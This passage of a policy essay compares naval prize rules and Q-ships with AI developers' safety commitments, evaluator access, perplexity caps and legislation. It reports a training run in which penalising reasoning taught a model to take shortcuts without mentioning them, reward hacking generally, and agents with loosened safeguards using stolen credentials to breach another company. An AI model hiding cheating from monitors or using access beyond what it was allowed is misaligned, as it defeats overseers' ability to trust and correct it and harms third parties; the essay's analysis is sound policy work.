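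A spy can pose as an employee. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company's security is weak, so a company that breaks its security commitment may go unpunished until someone steals the weights, and it may not notice the theft. One theft could be ruinous because nobody can reliably take back copied weights. But that loss would come from inadequate security, whereas a submarine could be lost because it obeyed the law.

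Rivals therefore give a developer little reason to abandon weight security altogether, but the developer may well promise too little or lower its standard to one it can meet.

### Publishing incidents and test results

In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that this seemed to break promises the company had made to the US government and at international meetings, including a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release.

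Outsiders could easily spot this breach without access to Google's computers or guesses about its intentions, because the model was on sale and the document was missing. A late or missing report is about as visible as breaches get in this field, but the omission of the worst result from a published report is much harder to detect.

Publication helps competitors a little, since they can learn from a report without publishing one themselves. Anthropic reserves the right to remove trade secrets and dangerous details from its Risk Reports. To limit abuse, it promises to disclose every redaction and to show the full report to at least 200 employees. It must also commission an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would stop readers from judging the risk themselves.

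A competitor could also exploit a developer's candour. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A rival that had similar problems but kept quiet might look safer. However, customers may distrust a company that never reports anything, and laws that require every developer to report would remove much of the advantage of silence.

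### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and examine its training, tests and internal use of models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September 2026 by pledging the same. Anthropic's promise thus led its rival to offer more openness.

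OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomed them but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one group's terms:

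- Its staff will have six weeks inside OpenAI, with access to several models, selected alignment tests and the models' unedited written reasoning.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request.
- OpenAI doesn't pay the group, but provides computing power, devices and a workspace.
- OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its report.
- It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
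- The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee receives the findings in full.

If Apollo is right that severe risks can arise long before a model is released, the ban on publishing results about internal models covers much of what embedded evaluators are there to see.

A developer has a fair reason for some of these limits. Evaluators see trade secrets and could take that knowledge to a rival they later join. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. But outsiders can't easily tell a limit that protects trade secrets from one that protects the company's reputation.

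An evaluator may also be less independent than it looks. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the programme resembles contract work, and he cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The most useful protection is the evaluators' right to describe the limits of their evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to its pilot, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce used a similar right to announce, before its work began, that its access was not comparable to an employee's. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. The change became public in less than three weeks, and without this right it might have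 stayed private.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 bears on this commitment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

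The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He also said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

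OpenAI hasn't specified what information it believes the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. If OpenAI is right, evaluator access creates a real risk of leaks that a developer has to control. If the researchers are right, a company can reduce evaluators' access without changing any agreement, because its staff will become afraid to talk. Apollo's terms make this more serious because, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

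No rival developer caused the trouble in either account. Evaluator access seems more likely to fail because a company wants to protect its secrets or its image than because a competitor exploits it.

### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs that a model is cheating. Some developers avoid penalising this reasoning during training, because a model penalised for mentioning a shortcut may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

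Google broke this rule by accident and described the result in October 2026. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good grade without properly doing the task, had also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the findings, which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any product:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
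- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, undisclosed shortcuts became about four times as common. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 by the end, and the number it didn't disclose rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation, although two runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

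*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise written reasoning. A developer that does penalise it weakens its own monitoring and may end up selling a model that cheats customers without leaving a trace. Following the rule gives competitors no extra advantage.

A developer has a selfish reason to keep the rule only if it notices the damage. Google's model would have seemed to be improving to anyone who monitored only its reasoning. A hurried team might therefore break the rule by mistake, or be pleased with the result.

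Keeping the rule doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at release because no test for it existed.

A broader promise to keep models' reasoning readable would be easier to exploit. If somebody found a way for models to reason more efficiently without readable text, a developer that refused to use it would fall behind rivals that adopted it. Balesni's job at OpenAI included working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI, which makes sense if no company can safely keep the broader promise on its own.

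### What would count as an AI Q-ship?

Q-ships exploited the requirement that a submarine approach a harmless-looking ship before sinking it. An AI counterpart would have to use another developer's safety rule against that developer in a similar way.

A developer could exploit a rival's safety commitment by falsely claiming to comply with safety constraints itself. Anthropic promises to delay its most advanced models if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk of catastrophe. A competitor that only pretended to have done so could, in principle, make Anthropic wait. This would be difficult, because the other competitors would also have to look safe and Anthropic requires strong evidence. If the deception were discovered, honest developers would find it harder to convince anyone that they were restraining themselves.

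A rival might instead misuse access that a developer grants for safety research. An impostor with such access could learn trade secrets or use a model with fewer safeguards. The developer might respond by shutting out real researchers, whose work also protects the public.

None of the main disputes and incidents of 2026 is a documented case of either. OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers was about their handling of information, and neither side's account suggests that they were secretly working for a competitor. OpenAI's evaluator programme fell short of Altman's pledge, but the evaluators disclosed their terms. Some developers accuse rivals of training on their models' outputs. A rival that did this might pose as an ordinary customer, but it would be abusing a commercial service rather than a safety rule.

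In the Hugging Face incident, as in these possibilities, an exception made for safety testing contributed to an attack, although no competitor planned it. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to fully test their hacking ability, and the agents then used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems.

This record is only weak evidence that nobody has tried such a deception, because a successful impostor might never be discovered. Q-ships were secret too, but submarine crews that survived an encounter could warn others.

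Developers also have an advantage over submarine commanders, who had to identify a ship through a periscope. A company can spend weeks checking a researcher's identity and employer, grant access in stages, and monitor how the researcher uses it. It needs these checks if an impostor could do great harm. For example, if one impostor did 200 times as much harm as a genuine researcher did good, open access would stop being worthwhile once about one applicant in 200 was an impostor.

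### Where the comparison may fail

A developer that misjudges a rival usually loses money, staff or influence and can try again, but a submarine crew that misjudged a ship often couldn't. Most of the commitments in the table are therefore safer to keep than the prize rules were. The difference shrinks if a company's leaders believe that the next system will decide the contest permanently. They may then treat a delay of a few months as a final defeat, even if that belief is wrong.

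Unlike Britain and Germany, which had no authority above them, American developers have a government that can make them all obey the same rule. Such a rule removes much of what one developer could gain from another's restraint. In its paper on democratic governance, OpenAI asks for common transparency rules and for government action that would help developers slow down together. But American and Chinese companies have no common regulator, so their position is closer to that of the two navies.

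A catastrophe could also harm every developer, including the one that caused it, so a company's leaders have less reason to exploit a rival's pause. As with the race models, this reasoning applies best to losing control of a very powerful system. It does much less to discourage companies from exploiting a rival's safeguards against misuse.

The most basic objection is that the prize rules never suited submarines. Fisher had warned before the war that a submarine lacked the space and crew to follow them, even against harmless targets. On this view, exploitation had little to do with the rules' collapse, and the lesson for AI is to avoid rules that nobody can follow.

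The naval record supports only part of this objection. Arnauld's career and the heavy sinkings of late 1916 suggest that commanders could follow the rules in some waters, against some ships, as long as they were allowed to leave crews in lifeboats. The stricter test of 1930 did not count a lifeboat in mid-ocean as a place of safety, which made it much harder to meet whatever the enemy did.

To tell the two explanations apart for an AI commitment, we can ask whether a developer could keep it if it had no competitors. Such a developer could keep an open-ended pause, though it would lose progress, so the main threat to that promise comes from rivals. It still couldn't keep a promise to stop the most capable state hackers, because it doesn't know how. Agreement among developers could help them keep a pause, but the promise about hackers needs better security or more modest terms.

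## Proposals for common limits, verification and law

When one developer waits, its rivals can gain on it without doing anything hostile. A limit on all the leading developers would remove most of that gain, as long as each could tell that the others were keeping to it. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the main American AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down.

### The September statements

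On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026). Six days later, leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. The table combines the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) with an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

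| Leader | What he said | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Anthropic would let evaluators in by itself, but common limits need other companies and governments |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None that day |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | He welcomed federal standards, but said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption |
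| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction | The details "need working through" |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

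He also put a limit on the second step, writing that if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Their joint restraint would therefore be a competitor-contingent commitment, a safety promise whose force depends on what rivals do. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown without China could hardly gain the year or two he wanted.

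The AP report listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put its sale off for the year. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He said their statements would otherwise look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Both companies held back some work that autumn, which partly answers his challenge.

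The White House's position also shifted. By late November, developers had agreed under a White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set safety standards and best practices. Amodei credited the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

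OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a text has three words, and a model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model did about as well as if it had picked each word from four equally likely options. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

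Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example score 1.39 and 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

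Progress towards that range has become much faster. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. From those scores, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years. At the new rate it would take less than five months, so developers would have little time to agree on a limit in that range.

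A common cap would limit what the leader risks by stopping. If a leader pauses alone, its rivals can catch up and then keep going. Under a cap that everyone keeps, they can catch up with the leader but can't overtake it. The leader may still lose its whole lead, which is a good reason to hesitate, but it can't end up 21 months behind, as it does in the earlier example of a two-year pause.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet include the parts that would make a cap dependable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

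### What the measure misses

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Disclosure that helps only competitors is a disadvantage they can exploit, and Kaplan's reply reduced it for OpenAI.

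Kaplan nevertheless argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, because it is measured after pretraining and does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127.

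In Kaplan's data, a third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3, about 0.88 against 0.90, but scored only 137. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

A cap would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat to get them. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

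Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers facing a cap would work harder on everything it didn't cover.

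Scores are also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that developers split text into tokens in different ways and train on different data, both of which affect the score. These problems seem fixable. Ivanov adjusted for the differences in tokens and got similar results on ordinary web text, code and other data. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

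### What evasion would do to honest developers

Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. Larsen and colleagues think an auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or choose data that worsened its perplexity in a way that was hard to undo.

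Suppose two developers agree not to build models that score below 0.70. One keeps the agreement, while the other builds a model that would score 0.65 if trained normally but adjusts its training so that the official score is 0.71. Both appear to comply, and the honest developer falls behind without knowing why.

If somebody exposes the trick, the honest developer's score also becomes less convincing, much as the *Baralong*'s use of an American flag made the flag less convincing on real American ships. The honest developer may have to open more of its data and methods to auditors to prove a score that nobody had doubted before. Even auditors may sometimes be unable to tell whether an unusual training method is a trick or a genuine improvement. Britain and Germany had the same difficulty with guns on merchant ships, and each settled the question in its own favour.

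A cap also becomes more tempting to break over time. Developers can keep discovering better training methods while the cap is in force, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke it could use all of them at once. Thieves or leakers could also pass the unused methods to developers outside the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with R = 3 and P = 1, increasing the temptation T from 5 to 9 raises the patience threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, so an agreement that is stable at first might not be stable a year later.

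Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would also prefer to limit research on pretraining methods, so that a cheater would have less unused progress to exploit. But new ideas are easier for a company to hide than large training runs, so this limit would need more intrusive checks.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that a law on frontier AI include at least five things:

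1. risk assessments by developers
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators with access like an employee's
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The first two would reduce what a rival gains by skipping its own tests, since it would have to do similar work. But the rival could still overtake a developer that responded to a bad result more cautiously than the law required.

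Embedded evaluators address a developer's doubts about its rivals. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's pilot agreements showed how far a company can narrow evaluators' access when it writes the terms. A law could set a minimum level of access for every developer, so that none could gain by allowing less. OpenAI has backed one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

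Evaluators need more than access. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted agreed ways of measuring risk, channels for reporting failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. The commission that examined bombing or submarine attacks after a war could establish who had broken the rules, but too late to help the victims. Similarly, an evaluator who can only report after a dangerous training run has finished is too late to stop it.

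The speed limit is the most specific part of Amodei's plan. After training a new frontier model, a developer would at first wait 60 to 90 days before using it for internal AI research. He called the wait "a control rod" for the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Rivals can gain on Anthropic by skipping the 14-day wait it has adopted voluntarily. If every developer waits 60 days, none can gain this way, and two companies that start three months apart stay roughly three months apart.

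A badly drafted waiting period could create a new weakness, however. If a developer sold its new model to the public during the 60 days, competitors could use it for their own research while the developer could not. The law would have to cover competitors' use as well, or make the developer delay the release.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. That is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, so the wait would need to be longer or other limits would have to provide most of the delay.

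### A standards body and the antitrust problem

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release when their leaders made the September statements. The idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that most American brokerage firms must join and that can fine or expel them.

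If every developer had to take the same tests, none could gain customers by skipping them. The body overseeing the tests would need the power to make developers delay the release of models that failed, and it would have to include every serious competitor. If membership were voluntary, a developer that expected to fail could leave.

Musk proposed instead that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate faults, delay a release and learn how the model works. Submitting to a safety test would therefore let rivals exploit the developer, a problem that an independent tester could largely avoid.

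Competition law limits what companies can arrange by themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output, and it may be illegal even if the companies have good intentions. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

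Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption, which is also reasonable because each company can improve its own safeguards, publish its results and announce its own limits. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal in a similar way, with each developer adopting the common limits on its own.

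Separate promises carry less legal risk than a contract, but they are also easier to withdraw. If three developers announce the same cap and one abandons it, the other two can't sue for breach because they all deliberately avoided making a contract. A statute would avoid most of this problem, since companies that stopped at a legal limit would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. It could also bind developers that didn't want to join.

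### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act already place duties on frontier developers. Companies can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; don't punish employees who report serious dangers | $1 million per violation |
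| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Assess the most serious risks, decide whether they are acceptable before proceeding, and report serious incidents | For breaking the Act itself, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

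These rules mainly reduce what a developer can gain through secrecy. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company that quietly abandons a safeguard risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. Duties to report incidents likewise reduce the advantage of keeping quiet about them.

None of the three sets a common capability limit or a waiting period. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. Developers following the EU Code decide whether risks are acceptable largely by criteria they write themselves. A cautious developer can still lose ground to a competitor that lawfully promises less.

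The American laws also carry small penalties. SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. The fine alone would rarely deter a company from skipping a safeguard if doing so brought a product to market a month earlier. The EU's 3% fine is more likely to deter it.

Some of these rules also depend on how much computing power a developer used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments had assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan's objection to perplexity limits is similar. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by also counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not what a model uses when it reasons about a question.

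### Making restraint believable

Governments face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If those states aren't convinced, they might start a war to stop the United States from getting the technology. The paper is about how a country uses an advantage, not whether it slows down, but some of its methods could also apply to companies.

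One method, known as tying one's hands, is to increase the penalty for breaking a promise. A government can promise in public, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. A company can do this too, but Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause suggests that a company can survive the embarrassment. A company could instead deposit money with an outside body and forfeit it if evaluators found a breach.

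Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with such promises. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gain from breaking a promise may come to far exceed the penalty. A $1 billion deposit would deter a company that stood to gain $500 million by cheating, but not one whose next model could earn it $10 billion. The deposit would have to grow with the potential gain.

The second is the type shift problem. A promise may be sincere when made, but the people in charge can change, or change their minds. Germany's leaders gave the *Sussex* promise in May 1916, and by January 1917 Hindenburg and Ludendorff had more say over whether to keep it. A company, too, can get a new chief executive or more impatient shareholders.

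A foreclosure guarantee avoids both difficulties by making the forbidden act very hard or impossible. The paper's ideas, some of them speculative, include escrow arrangements and hardware that prevents certain capabilities. A company could give an independent body control over part of its computing power. Its managers' intentions would then matter less, because the company couldn't start a very large training run without approval.

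But a company that can't resume also can't respond if a competitor cheats. The guarantee makes a developer more trustworthy but also more exposed, much like a submarine that has surfaced beside a steamer. It would be safer if rivals gave it at the same time, or if it expired after a few months unless all of them renewed it.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. A rival state may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. The same applies to companies in a stag hunt, where each wants to hold back if the others do. If a developer would hold back at a 50% chance that its rival will cooperate, and currently puts the chance at 45%, slightly better evidence would be enough to persuade it.

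### Do the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A rich company can pay for auditors and legal advice, and withstand a 90-day wait, more easily than a small one can. If the largest developers also run the standards body, they can choose tests that suit their own products and so use restraint to exploit competitors.

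Amodei's proposals fit this charge only partly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Amodei also says that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for one weak national rule and a shield against lawsuits. However, he supports tighter controls on chip exports. He has security reasons for this, but the controls would also directly hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

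Who bears the burden depends on the rule. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, and a perplexity cap would stop the leader first while others caught up. Requiring every developer to use evaluators or undergo a long wait would burden small companies more than large ones, unless the rule applied only above a high level of capability.

A self-interested proposal can still make people safer. Britain's 1922 proposal to abolish submarines clearly served its own interests, but abolition might also have saved thousands of merchant sailors. The other four powers refused to give up their submarines, however, and Chinese developers have as little reason to accept limits that mainly preserve an American lead.
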